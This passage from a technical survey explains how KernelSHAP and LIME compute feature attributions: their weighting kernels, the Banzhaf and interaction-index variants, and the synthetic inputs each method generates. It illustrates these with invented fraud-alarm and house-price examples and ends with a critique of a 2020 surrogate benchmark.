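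Let $u(S)=v(S)-v(\varnothing)$, and let $c$ be the total to divide, $f(x)-v(\varnothing)$. At the minimum, moving a little credit from one feature to another can't reduce the loss. So the weighted errors on the coalitions that contain feature $i$ must have the same sum for every $i$:

$$\sum_{S\ni i}\pi(|S|)\Bigl(u(S)-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr)=\lambda.$$

The sum leaves out the full coalition, which the constraint already covers. Since the other features' attributions total $c-\phi_i$, one can collect the terms in $\phi_i$. Their coefficient is the total weight of the coalitions that contain $i$ but lack some other given feature. There are $\binom{M-2}{k-1}$ of these for each size $k$, and the Shapley kernel gives every size a total of exactly $1/M$, so the coefficient is $(M-1)/M$. Solving for $\phi_i$, and choosing $\lambda$ so that the attributions sum to $c$, gives

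$$\phi_i=\frac{c}{M}+\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(M-|S|)!}{M!}\,u(S)-\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,u(S).$$

This is the Shapley formula with its differences written out, and $c/M$ is the full coalition's term.

### A bad fit with the right coefficients

The derivation does not require the errors to be small. For example, suppose an invented fraud alarm goes off only if a payment is large, foreign and made at night. The baseline is a payment with none of these properties, so $v$ is 1 if all three features are present and 0 otherwise. When the features are added in random order, each comes last a third of the time. A feature adds 1 when it comes last and 0 otherwise, so each Shapley value is 1/3.

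The surrogate with these coefficients outputs 1/3 for any one feature and 2/3 for any two, but the correct output is 0 in both cases. A function that always returned 0 would fit those six coalitions perfectly. Yet 1/3 is exactly each feature's Shapley value. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) describes the additive function as a summary of each player's average contribution, which is useful even if the game itself isn't additive. The coefficients are therefore justified by the axioms, applied to whichever $v$ the user chose, rather than by how well the surrogate fits.

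The choice of kernel affects the coefficients only if features interact. If $v$ is additive, as it is for a linear model with marginal sampling, $g$ can match it everywhere. Any positive weights then give the same coefficients, because zero error is the minimum under all of them.

### Other ways to compute the same numbers

Chen and colleagues describe four equivalent ways to write the Shapley value, including as the solution to a least squares problem, as a sum over coalitions, and as an average over the orders in which features can be added. The average over orders leads to permutation sampling, which draws a random order, switches the features on one by one, records each change in $v$, then repeats the process and averages each feature's changes. The attributions still sum to the right total because the changes along each order do.

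The last one uses an integral. Let $D_i(q)$ be the expected change in $v$ from adding feature $i$ when each other feature is already present with probability $q$, independently of the rest. Then

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1 D_i(q)\,dq.$$

For the fraud alarm, adding a feature changes $v$ only if the other two are present, which has probability $q^2$. The integral of $q^2$ from 0 to 1 is 1/3, as before.

Tree algorithms can avoid sampling coalitions. With one background row, each value in a hybrid row comes from either $x$ or that background row, so the algorithm can work out which features must be present for the hybrid row to reach a given leaf. Each leaf therefore defines a small game that involves only the features on its path. In the earlier renting example, with a baseline applicant who neither rents nor has missed a payment, the hybrid row reaches the leaf with output 1 only if both features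 are present. Each feature arrives second in half of the orders, so each gets an attribution of 1/2. The marginal version of this algorithm adds up the attributions from these games over leaves and background rows, and its running time grows linearly with the size of the tree and the number of rows.

Chen and colleagues tested the sampling methods on boosted tree models, using this tree algorithm as the ground truth. All the methods, including KernelSHAP's regression, estimated the same numbers. KernelSHAP, in a version that samples each coalition together with its complement, converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, two methods that estimate each feature separately did better, probably because they can do less sampling for features that hardly matter.

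SHAP values can legitimately be read as a linear surrogate $g$, because any list of attributions defines one, whether or not anyone fitted it. Lundberg and Lee also treat every explanation as a model in its own right. But on this reading, $g$ is a way of writing the values down. Their definition needs only $v$ and the Shapley formula, and the regression is one way to compute them from $v$.

### Changing only the weights

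One could choose different weights while keeping $v$ and the linear form. The simplest alternative weights every coalition equally, including the empty and full ones, and leaves the intercept free. Each coefficient is then the average of $v$ over coalitions with the feature minus the average over coalitions without it. For the fraud alarm, this is 1/4 − 0 = 1/4.

This is the Banzhaf value, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, who studied weighted voting:

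$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{M-1}}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

The Banzhaf value averages a feature's contribution over all coalitions equally, while the Shapley value averages it over the orders in which features can be added. In the notation of the integral above, the Banzhaf value is $D_i(1/2)$, because choosing a coalition uniformly at random is the same as including each feature with probability one half.

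| Features present | $v$ | $g$ with the Shapley kernel | $g$ with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Equal weights give a better overall fit, with a squared error of 0.50 summed over the eight coalitions, compared with 1.67 for the Shapley kernel. But the surrogate with equal weights predicts 1/2 for the actual payment, for which the alarm outputs 1, and its attributions sum to 3/4. A fidelity score over coalitions would rank this surrogate higher, even though it gets the prediction being explained wrong.

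With three features, the Shapley kernel's finite weights are all 1/3, so these two regressions differ only in how they treat the empty and full coalitions. The finite weights matter from four features on. Suppose the fraud alarm has a fourth feature, the day of the week, which has no effect. The Shapley kernel gives attributions of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. Keeping the constraints but making the finite weights equal gives 5/16, 5/16, 5/16 and 1/16. These attributions still sum to 1, but the day of the week gets credit despite having no effect.

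In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) work out which property of the weights produces which axiom. Least squares gives linearity with any weights. Symmetry requires weights that depend only on a coalition's size, and efficiency requires infinite weights on the empty and full coalitions. Among weights that meet these conditions, only the Shapley kernel also satisfies the dummy axiom. The Banzhaf value satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom but not efficiency.

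In return, when two features are merged into a single player, that player's Banzhaf value is the sum of the two original values, which the Shapley value does not guarantee. Merging "large" and "foreign" in the three-feature alarm gives a two-player game in which each player gets 1/2 under either rule. That equals the sum of the original Banzhaf values, 1/4 + 1/4, but is less than the sum of the original Shapley values, 1/3 + 1/3. So if one-hot columns or pixels are grouped before running SHAP, the group's score may not equal the sum of its members' scores.

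The Banzhaf value may also be less sensitive to errors in $v$. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, treat each attribution rule as a matrix that multiplies the list of all $v(S)$, and bound how much it can magnify an error in that list. With ten features, the bound is 0.06 for Banzhaf, 0.45 for Shapley and 3.3 for leave-one-out, which scores each feature by the drop in output when that feature alone is missing. These bounds apply when the error is measured by its Euclidean length. If one instead limits the largest error on any single coalition, all three rules have the same bound. Shapley's main advantage is that its attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, so Banzhaf is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't need that property.

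### Where LIME's weights fall

LIME's kernel has a bandwidth, which controls how quickly the weight falls as features go missing. Lin and colleagues write the kernel in LIME's software as

$$w(S)=\exp\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{|S|/M}\bigr)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

As $\sigma^2$ grows, every weight approaches 1, so the coefficients approach the Banzhaf values. As $\sigma^2$ shrinks, the full coalition outweighs all the others, the coalitions missing one feature outweigh the rest, and the coefficients approach the leave-one-out scores. For the fraud alarm, each feature's leave-one-out score is 1, because removing any one of them turns the alarm off. So the same $v$ and linear form can give each feature a score of 1/4, 1/3 or 1, depending on the weights.

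Lin and colleagues derive the Banzhaf limit from an older theorem. They support the leave-one-out limit with an informal argument and numerical checks, but do not prove it. A slightly different kernel makes both limits easy to see. Pelegrina and colleagues write tabular LIME's weight as $\exp(-a/\alpha^2)$, where $a$ is the number of absent features. Each absent feature multiplies this weight by the same factor. If every coalition appears once and there is no penalty, the regression therefore behaves as if each feature were present independently with probability

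$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\alpha^2}},$$

and its coefficient for feature $i$ is exactly $D_i(q)$. A large bandwidth gives $q=1/2$, which is Banzhaf, and a small one gives $q=1$, which is leave-one-out. The Shapley value averages over all $q$ from 0 to 1. No single bandwidth does that, although one may happen to match it in a particular game.

LIME's default settings are close to the Banzhaf end. Pelegrina and colleagues give the tabular default as $\alpha^2=0.75M$, which makes $q$ about 0.53 for 10 features and 0.51 for 25. Lin and colleagues compare the matrices for LIME and Banzhaf with 10 to 25 features and find almost no difference at the default settings for images, text or tables. The entries of the Banzhaf matrix are themselves tiny at these sizes, which weakens this evidence, but the values of $q$ support the same conclusion.

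How much this matters depends on the interactions in $v$. If $v$ contains only separate effects and interactions between pairs of features, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are identical, because the average of $q$ over the interval is 1/2, the same as its value at the midpoint. The two values differ once three or more features interact. For an alarm that needs ten conditions at once, each feature's Shapley value is 0.1, while its Banzhaf value is 1/512, or about 0.002.

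Changing the weights can change the sign of a feature's attribution. Suppose that being foreign also lowers the fraud alarm's output by 0.3, whatever else is true of the payment. The Shapley value of being foreign is then 1/3 − 0.3, which is slightly positive, and its Banzhaf value is 1/4 − 0.3, which is slightly negative. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, report such a reversal for a decision tree with ten features and attribute it to LIME's kernel. The kernel is a plausible cause, but they compared their method with LIME's whole open-source implementation, so other differences between the programs could have contributed.

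### Adding interactions to the surrogate

The other way to change the regression is to give $g$ a different form. With a term for every pair of features, it becomes

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i z'_i+\sum_{i<j}\phi_{ij}z'_iz'_j.$$

If one keeps the Shapley kernel, the coefficients are Tsai and colleagues' Faithful Shapley Interaction index, or Faith-Shap. For the three-feature alarm, they are −1/6 for each feature and +1/2 for each pair, and the squared error is 0.17 instead of 1.67. According to *TT-FSI* (2026), the fit is exact if $v$ has no interactions involving more features than those in the surrogate.

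But the coefficient of a single feature is no longer its Shapley value. Being foreign can never lower the output of the original alarm, yet its coefficient is −1/6, because the pair terms add too much and the single terms subtract the excess. Reporting −1/6 as the feature's contribution would mislead readers.

Faith-Shap satisfies natural extensions of all four Shapley axioms. Features that behave alike get the same scores, a feature with no effect on $v$ gets zero in every term that includes it, and the scores of features and pairs together sum to the total. What doesn't survive is uniqueness. Once pairs have their own scores, several indices satisfy the four axioms, and Faith-Shap is the only one of them that is also a best fit under some weighting of coalitions. The Shapley–Taylor index satisfies the same four but assigns higher-order effects to the largest interactions it allows. The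 older Shapley interaction index keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single features and adds pair scores on top, so it loses efficiency. The results for the fraud alarm are:

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Faith-Banzhaf (equal weights) | −1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

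Tsai and colleagues argue that requiring a best fit is more natural than the extra axioms behind the other indices. In one of their examples, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1, but each pair loses 0.2 through friction, so the full team produces 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. The ordinary Shapley values and the Shapley–Taylor scores are all zero. Faith-Shap gives each person about 0.95 and each pair about −0.19, which describes the team much better. But fit alone can't settle which index is better, because *KernelSHAP-IQ* shows that the Shapley interaction index also solves a weighted least-squares problem, with a different rule for building the approximation from the scores.

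One can recover the Shapley values from the larger surrogate. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, prove that splitting each interaction coefficient equally among its members is enough:

$$\phi_i^{\text{Shapley}}=\phi_i+\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\phi_T}{|T|}.$$

For the alarm, each feature belongs to two pairs and gets half of each pair's interaction term, so its total is −1/6 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/3. The theorem holds for any choice of interaction terms. Pelegrina and colleagues get Shapley values from another surrogate, the Choquet integral. This piecewise linear function allows for interactions, and its parameters can be the Shapley values and interaction indices themselves. So SHAP values don't determine the form of the surrogate. An analyst can fit a richer function and still report ordinary SHAP values, or report its interaction terms to answer a different question.

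### Estimation error and a change of target

With 30 features there are more than a billion coalitions, so in practice KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of them. The sampling error is easy to confuse with the effect of changing the kernel, because both change the attributions and both involve "weights". Sampling error disappears once the sample includes every coalition, but the kernel's effect, such as the gap between 1/3 and 1/4 for the fraud alarm, remains.

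Fumagalli and colleagues' version of the regression separates the surrogate model from the sampling scheme. If $p(S)$ is the probability of drawing coalition $S$, each draw gets the weight $\pi(|S|)/p(S)$. Dividing by $p(S)$ offsets how often each coalition is drawn, so the target remains the Shapley value whatever $p$ is. KernelSHAP originally drew coalitions in proportion to the kernel $\pi$, which makes this ratio constant, so every draw counts equally. Without the correction, the target would depend on the sampling scheme. For example, if an analyst drew coalitions uniformly, counted each draw equally and left the intercept free, the estimate would converge to the Banzhaf value as the number of draws grew.

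Tabular LIME has no such correction. As Pelegrina and colleagues describe it, LIME marks a feature as present when its generated value is close enough to the value in $x$. How often each coalition appears therefore depends on the data generator, and LIME applies its kernel without dividing by that frequency. In this respect, LIME's generator and regression are harder to separate than KernelSHAP's.

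Olsen and Jullum's experiments vary only the estimation method. They computed $v(S)$ once for each coalition and gave the same values to every sampling method, so the exact Shapley values were known and fixed. Standard KernelSHAP weights a sampled coalition by how many times it was drawn, which adds noise. Olsen and Jullum replace that count with its expected value, given that the coalition was drawn at least once. Their best method needed 5% to 50% fewer coalitions than the shap library's to reach the same accuracy. Weighting the sampled coalitions by the raw Shapley kernel performed poorly unless the sample included nearly all coalitions, because it ignores that some coalitions were much more likely than others to be sampled.

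Interaction terms can also be used just to reduce sampling error. PolySHAP fits them to the sampled coalitions and then splits them to estimate the ordinary Shapley values. In tests on 15 games from tabular, image, text and synthetic data, adding interactions made the estimates more accurate, as long as the sample was large enough to fit the extra terms.

However, Fumagalli and colleagues prove that adding all the pair terms to the linear regression leaves its SHAP estimates exactly the same under paired sampling, a common practice in which the sample includes the complement of every coalition in it. This holds as long as there are enough coalitions to fit the regression with pair terms. Someone who sees only the SHAP values from such a sample can't tell which of the two surrogates produced them.

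## The synthetic inputs that SHAP generates

KernelSHAP's regression works with coalitions, but the model $f$ needs complete rows. The choice of coalition weights and reference distribution $r$ determines which rows $f$ receives. The literature usually presents the two separately, but multiplying them gives a data generator that one can compare directly with LIME's.

### The distribution written out

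To draw one synthetic input, first draw a coalition $S$ that is neither empty nor full, with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel $\pi$:

$$p(S)=\frac{\pi(|S|)}{\sum_{T\neq\varnothing,\,\text{all}}\pi(|T|)}.$$

Then copy the values of $x$ for the features in $S$ and draw the others from $r$. The first step is well known. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) has it as a one-line formula, and *Improving KernelSHAP* also treats the coalition as a random variable. Adding the second step gives the distribution of whole rows:

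$$Q_x(z)=\sum_{S\neq\varnothing,\,\text{all}}p(S)\,\mathbf 1[z_S=x_S]\;r(z_{\bar S}).$$

This is a mixture with one component for each of the $2^M-2$ coalitions. The indicator $\mathbf 1[z_S=x_S]$ is 1 if the row $z$ agrees with $x$ on $S$ and 0 otherwise. (For continuous features, a point mass at $x_S$ takes its place.)

The sum leaves out the empty and full coalitions because KernelSHAP always includes them rather than sampling them. The model also runs on the rows they produce, but those rows are real because the full coalition gives $x$ itself and the empty one gives the background rows.

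The regression normally uses the average output for each coalition, but it could use single rows from $Q_x$. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) write the sampled version of the regression this way in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*. Both versions give the same coefficients, because $g$ has one output for all the rows of a coalition, so the scatter of $f$ around its average for those rows only adds a constant to the squared error. In this sense, KernelSHAP fits its surrogate to data from $Q_x$.

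### How many values come from $x$

There are $\binom{M}{k}$ coalitions of size $k$, so the total weight of that size is

$$\binom{M}{k}\cdot\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}=\frac{M-1}{k(M-k)}\;\propto\;\frac{1}{k(M-k)}.$$

With four features, these totals are 1, 3/4 and 1, as before, so sizes one, two and three have probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. In general,

$$P(|S|=k)=\frac{M}{2H_{M-1}\,k(M-k)},\qquad H_{M-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{M-1}.$$

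Olsen and Jullum sample from this distribution without listing every coalition by first drawing the coalition's size, then picking that many features at random. With ten features, 39% of the draws keep either one feature or nine, and only 7% keep five. The distribution is symmetric, so each feature keeps its value from $x$ with probability 1/2.

When there are few features, the software evaluates every coalition once and then weights the results by the kernel. With four features, six of the 14 coalitions have size two. These six supply 43% of the rows but only 27% of the weight, so anyone who reuses the rows also needs the weights.

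These probabilities are also specific to KernelSHAP. Permutation sampling, for example, visits sizes one, two and three equally often. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) describes a third method, Leverage SHAP, which samples sizes almost uniformly. All three methods estimate the same Shapley values, so one can't tell from a list of SHAP values which synthetic inputs produced it.

### A large house and a small flat

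Suppose a model predicts house prices from four features, and the background data has three rows. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Area (m²) | Rooms | Year built | Distance to centre (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House to explain | 200 | 7 | 1930 | 12 |
| Background: small flat | 30 | 1 | 1975 | 2 |
| Background: terraced house | 90 | 4 | 1960 | 6 |
| Background: new family house | 150 | 5 | 2015 | 15 |

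With 14 coalitions and three background rows there are 42 synthetic inputs. Each has probability 1/33 if its coalition has one or three features and 1/66 if it has two. Here are six of them:

| Kept from the house | Rest from | Area | Rooms | Year | Distance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Small flat | 200 | 1 | 1975 | 2 | 1/33 |
| Area | Terraced house | 200 | 4 | 1960 | 6 | 1/33 |
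| Area | New family house | 200 | 5 | 2015 | 15 | 1/33 |
| Rooms, distance | Small flat | 30 | 7 | 1975 | 12 | 1/66 |
| Area, year, distance | Small flat | 200 | 1 | 1930 | 12 | 1/33 |
| Area, rooms, year | New family house | 200 | 7 | 1930 | 15 | 1/33 |

The last row is an ordinary house, a little further out than the original. The first row is a house with 200 square metres and one room. That combination makes up 1/11 of the mixture, and the opposite combination, seven rooms in 30 square metres, makes up another 1/11.

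How often does SHAP separate two features that belong together? A coalition of size $k$ contains exactly one of two given features with probability $2k(M-k)/(M(M-1))$. Averaging this over the sizes cancels the factor $k(M-k)$ and leaves

$$P(\text{one of the two from } x,\text{ the other from } r)=\frac{1}{H_{M-1}}.$$

The probability that a synthetic input separates a given pair of features, taking their values from different rows, is about 55% with four features, 35% with ten and 25% with thirty. Each pair is therefore separated less often when there are more features, but there are also more pairs, and every synthetic input separates at least $M-1$ of them. The harm depends on the data. Taking the distance to the centre from another row is usually harmless, but separating area from rooms can produce an unrealistic input because the two constrain each other.

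### Why real background rows aren't enough

Every value in the table above is real, and each background row describes a possible home, but joining parts of two rows can produce an impossible one. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate this with two features whose data points form a ring. The background points all lie on the ring, but most of the points on which KernelSHAP evaluates the model don't.

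Data on a circle of radius 1 show why. Let $x=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and take the background point $(1,\,0)$. Keeping the first feature of $x$ gives $(0.6,\,0)$, which is inside the circle, and keeping the second gives $(1,\,0.8)$, which is outside it. In general, keeping the first feature puts the synthetic input on the vertical line through $x$, and keeping the second puts it on the horizontal line through $x$. The model therefore receives inputs along a cross, and each line of the cross meets the circle at only two points. More background rows would fill in the cross but wouldn't move its points onto the circle.

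Besides the risk of extrapolation, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point out a security problem. Someone can train a classifier to tell hybrid rows from real ones, then use it to build a model that discriminates against real applicants but behaves harmlessly on hybrids. The model's marginal SHAP values would look fair.

Lee and colleagues give an example with loan applicants whose age determines their life stage. The applicant being explained is 35 and middle-aged. Keeping the age and filling in the rest from a 63-year-old gives a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". KernelSHAP ranked life stage as the most important feature, with a score of +0.23. When Lee and colleagues allowed only rows in which life stage matched age, its score fell to zero and age came first. They used every coalition and every background row in both calculations, so sampling error can't explain the change, and the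 impossible rows must have affected the ranking. The score of +0.23 still isn't a miscalculation, because the trained model does respond to a change in life stage alone.

A conditional reference distribution replaces $r(z_{\bar S})$ in the formula with $r(z_{\bar S}\mid x_S)$. On the ring, if the first feature is 0.6, the second can only be 0.8 or −0.8. With data spread evenly around the ring, half of the synthetic inputs are $x$ itself, and the others are $(0.6,\,-0.8)$ and $(-0.6,\,0.8)$. The cross shrinks to these three points, all on the ring. For the house, knowing the area would restrict the other features to those of homes with 200 square metres, so almost none of the synthetic inputs would have only one room.

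None of the three background rows has 200 square metres, so they can't be used to find those homes. Exact matching also fails when the only match is $x$ itself. In Lee and colleagues' data, only one applicant is 35, so a version of their method that traces rows back to the original records fills in all the other features with this applicant's own values, and the "synthetic" input is just $x$. A practical conditional generator has to fall between these extremes, using one of the estimators described earlier, and its rows are only as realistic as its estimate.

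### LIME's default generator for tables

LIME's generator is explicit, yet published descriptions of it disagree. Lahiri and Edakunni call it uniform, and Burger describes Gaussian noise scaled to the training data. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, describe a Gaussian centred on $x$. The defaults in LIME's documentation and the steps in LIME's source code show what happens if a user changes nothing:

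1. Cut each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data.
2. For each column separately, draw a bin with the frequency that it has in the training data. Categories work the same way.
3. Turn each numerical bin back into a number by drawing from a normal distribution truncated to the bin.
4. Repeat to get 5,000 rows, with $x$ itself as the first, and run $f$ on all of them.
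5. Recode each feature as 1 if it falls in the same bin or category as in $x$, and as 0 otherwise. The surrogate uses these ones and zeros as its inputs.
6. Weight each row by how many zeros it has.

For step 6, the code takes the Euclidean distance between the row's ones and zeros and a row of all ones. If $a$ features have changed bin, this distance is $\sqrt a$. The default kernel is $\sqrt{\exp(-d^2/w^2)}$ with width $w=0.75\sqrt M$, so the weight is

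$$\exp\left(-\frac{a}{1.125\,M}\right).$$

A row with every feature in a different bin from $x$ gets a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for $x$ itself, regardless of the number of features. This weighting is flatter than the version Pelegrina and colleagues give, which has 0.75 in place of 1.125.

Each of the conflicting descriptions fits some part of the program or some setting. The bins are roughly equally likely because they are quartiles, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), a mathematical analysis of the default implementation, treats the choice of bin as uniform. The documentation's summary of the class mentions the Gaussian noise, but the code uses it only if the user turns binning off. The noise is then centred on the training mean, or on $x$ if the user also turns on the sample_around_instance option, which has no effect while binning is on. LIME's *Releases* list both this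 option and the truncated normal distribution as later additions, so some descriptions may be of older versions.

| Setting | Numerical values come from | Distance from $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Default | A bin drawn by training frequency, then a truncated normal | Based on the number of features in a different bin |
| Binning off | A normal distribution around the training mean | Euclidean, in standardised units |
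| Binning off, sampling around $x$ | A normal distribution around $x$ | Euclidean, in standardised units |

LIME's default rows can be even less realistic than SHAP's. Because LIME draws every column separately, one row in 16 combines an area from the top quarter with a number of rooms from the bottom quarter, however strongly the two are related in the data. SHAP can also produce unrealistic combinations, but only between the values from $x$ and the values from the background row, since each set comes from one real home. LIME also generates new values instead of copying them from real homes, so it can produce a home with 1.4 rooms unless the user declares the number of rooms to be categorical.

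The generator also changes what LIME's coefficients measure. The resemblance between LIME's default weights and the Banzhaf value depends on every coalition appearing equally often, but a numerical feature lands in the same bin as $x$ only about a quarter of the time. With ten such features, the weighted regression behaves as if each were present with probability 0.27 instead of 0.5. An absent feature in LIME takes a value from another bin, while in SHAP it takes a draw from $r$, which may be close to the original value.

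### Two senses of "local"

People call both SHAP and LIME local methods, but a synthetic input can be close to $x$ either by having few changed features or by lying a small distance away. Replacing only the house's area with 30 square metres changes one of four features but produces a very different home. A house with 195 square metres, built in 1932 and 11.5 kilometres from the centre, has three changed features, but a buyer would hardly notice the difference.

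Lundberg and Lee use the first sense when they discuss LIME, and measure closeness in the space of on/off variables. Default tabular LIME also uses this sense, but with bins instead of exact values. The 195-square-metre house would probably count as identical to the original, since all its features likely fall in the same bins. With binning off, LIME uses the second sense. Poyiadzi and colleagues plotted the inputs that KernelSHAP, LIME and four other methods used around the same data point, and concluded that there is no consensus on what "local" should mean.

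KernelSHAP's weights don't favour rows near $x$, whether nearness means that few features were replaced or that their values changed little. The Shapley kernel gives the same weight to replacing $k$ features as to replacing all but $k$, and it doesn't depend on how large the changes are. KernelSHAP instead ties the surrogate to $x$ by requiring it to match $f(x)$ exactly. LIME has no such requirement and treats $x$ as one of 5,000 rows.

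Even so, SHAP uses many more rows that share most of their values with $x$ than LIME does. With ten features, 31% of SHAP's mixture keeps at least eight of $x$'s values. In default LIME, if all ten features are numerical, only 0.04% of rows, or about two in 5,000, have at least eight features in the same bins as $x$. LIME's default kernel raises these rows' share of the total weight to just 0.07%, so it does very little to make the explanation local.

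Ghalebikesabi and colleagues test how local the results are with a function that jumps. It equals $2x_2^2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise, and both features are independent and standard normal. With $x_2=2$ and $x_1$ positive, the four values of $v$ are 0.5 with nothing known, 2 with either feature known, and 8 with both. The Shapley value of the first feature is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(2-0.5)+\tfrac12(8-2)=3.75.$$

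This is the same whether $x_1$ is 0.01, right next to the jump, or 3, where no small change would matter. On the other side of the jump it is −3.75 at any distance. LIME's scores were also constant on each side in their experiment. A constant score is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know whether a small change would alter a decision, but it's reasonable for explaining why this prediction differs from the average, because the sign of $x_1$ matters equally at 0.01 and at 3.

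A linear model fitted near $x$ can give misleading scores. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also tested this approach, and when $x_1$ was between −0.4 and 0, the model gave the second feature a clearly positive score, although $x_2$ lowers the output everywhere on that side of the jump. The neighbourhood included points from the other side, and a linear function could not represent both. They instead propose Neighbourhood SHAP, which keeps the Shapley formula but draws the reference values from near $x$.

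### Why the distribution stays hidden

The software reduces the synthetic inputs to a short list of numbers before the user sees them. Suppose the model predicts prices of 900,000, 590,000 and 610,000 euros for the three hybrid homes generated for the coalition that keeps only the area of the house. KernelSHAP passes their average, 700,000, to the regression. The 200-square-metre home with one room has the highest predicted price, but nobody can tell from the average that it contributed so much.

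Real explanations involve far more rows. By default, SHAP's kernel explainer uses up to $2M+2048$ coalitions. For a model with 30 features and 100 background rows, it generates up to about 210,000 synthetic inputs to explain a single prediction. Averaging the model's outputs for each coalition reduces them to 2,108 numbers, and the regression reduces those to 30 attributions.

The notebook *Simple Kernel SHAP* in SHAP's documentation implements the process in a function of about 20 lines. For four features and one reference row of zeros, the function builds a table of 16 rows, runs the model on it and solves the regression. It returns the four attributions and the base value but not the table.

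LIME's explanation object doesn't contain the synthetic rows either. The difference is partly in how the two methods are documented. LIME's documentation describes generating "neighborhood data" by perturbing features, so users know there is a dataset to ask for. SHAP's documentation describes simulating "missing" features, which sounds more like an operation on $x$ than the creation of a dataset. SHAP's kernel explainer has attributes named synth_data, maskMatrix and kernelWeights, but the documentation lists them without describing them.

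The rows are fairly easy to recover in both libraries because the user supplies the function that runs the model, and a wrapper around this function can save every input. Comparing a saved SHAP row with $x$ usually shows which features SHAP kept from $x$, although this is ambiguous for a feature whose background value equals its value in $x$. In the newer SHAP interface, one can also call the masker directly with a chosen coalition and look at the rows it returns.

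## Why SHAP does not fit a grid of surrogates and data generators

Lahiri and Edakunni's benchmark is in effect a grid, with a row for each surrogate and a column for each data generator. Adding SHAP would have meant adding a column where other surrogates train on SHAP's synthetic inputs, and a row where SHAP's surrogate trains on other generators' inputs. The column is easy to fill in, but the row isn't, for two reasons that follow from SHAP's definition but don't appear in their paper.

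### The experiments of 2020

For each $x$, Lahiri and Edakunni train their generator, a neural network called CTGAN, on the 20 nearest rows of the training data. They call their surrogate a linear model tree.

They trained a random forest on each of seven public datasets and explained 25 predictions per forest. Each generator produced 500 synthetic inputs per prediction. On the four classification datasets, fidelity is the share of the forest's labels that the surrogate matches. On the three regression datasets, it is the surrogate's root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the forest's outputs. Lower values are better on this regression measure, and a surrogate that always predicts the average output scores 1.

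The table combines two of their experiments. All the scores are for LIME's synthetic inputs.

| Dataset | Linear model trained on LIME's inputs | Linear model tree trained on LIME's inputs | Linear model tree trained on CTGAN's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest fires (error) | 0.83 | 0.56 | 14.29 |
| Abalone (error) | 0.46 | 0.33 | 1.70 |
| Auto MPG (error) | 0.58 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Heart (labels matched) | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
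| Breast (labels matched) | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Banknote (labels matched) | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Pima (labels matched) | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The two surrogates trained on LIME's inputs differ only in their form, so comparing them isolates the effect of that form. The linear model tree outperforms the linear model on every dataset. An ordinary decision tree, taken from the rule-based method LORE, also outperformed the linear model on all four classification datasets. But Lahiri and Edakunni trained and tested on the same 500 points, which favours flexible surrogates. A linear model tree of depth four can have 16 leaves, each with its own regression on about 31 points, so some of its advantage may come from memorising those points.

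In their other experiment, Lahiri and Edakunni trained each surrogate only on its own generator's inputs and tested it on both generators' inputs. On the breast data, the linear model tree matched 99% of the labels on CTGAN's inputs and 62% on LIME's. LIME's linear model matched 93% on LIME's inputs and 91% on CTGAN's. They conclude that CTGAN represents the neighbourhood of $x$ better and with less noise.

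That doesn't follow, because the surrogate and its training data changed together. A more ordinary explanation is that LIME's inputs are more spread out than those of a generator trained on 20 neighbours, so the tree had to extrapolate and the linear model mostly didn't. The pattern is also less regular than they suggest. LIME's model transferred better on five datasets, but slightly worse on the heart (0.72 against 0.74) and abalone (1.71 against 1.70) datasets.

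Comparing the two columns for the linear model tree comes closer to isolating the generator's effect. The type of surrogate is the same, and the test inputs probably are too, since LIME's own scores are identical in both experiments. On the breast data, training on CTGAN's inputs instead of LIME's lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.62. Testing on the training points inflates the 0.98, but memorisation can hardly explain the rise from 0.56 to 14.29 on the forest fires. A complete comparison would also need LIME's linear model trained on CTGAN's inputs, which Lahiri and Edakunni did not report.

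Their version of LIME is also open to objection. They turned off its binning and sampled around $x$, so its surrogate took actual feature values as inputs. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) had already criticised another study for turning off the binning, which is part of what makes tabular LIME local.

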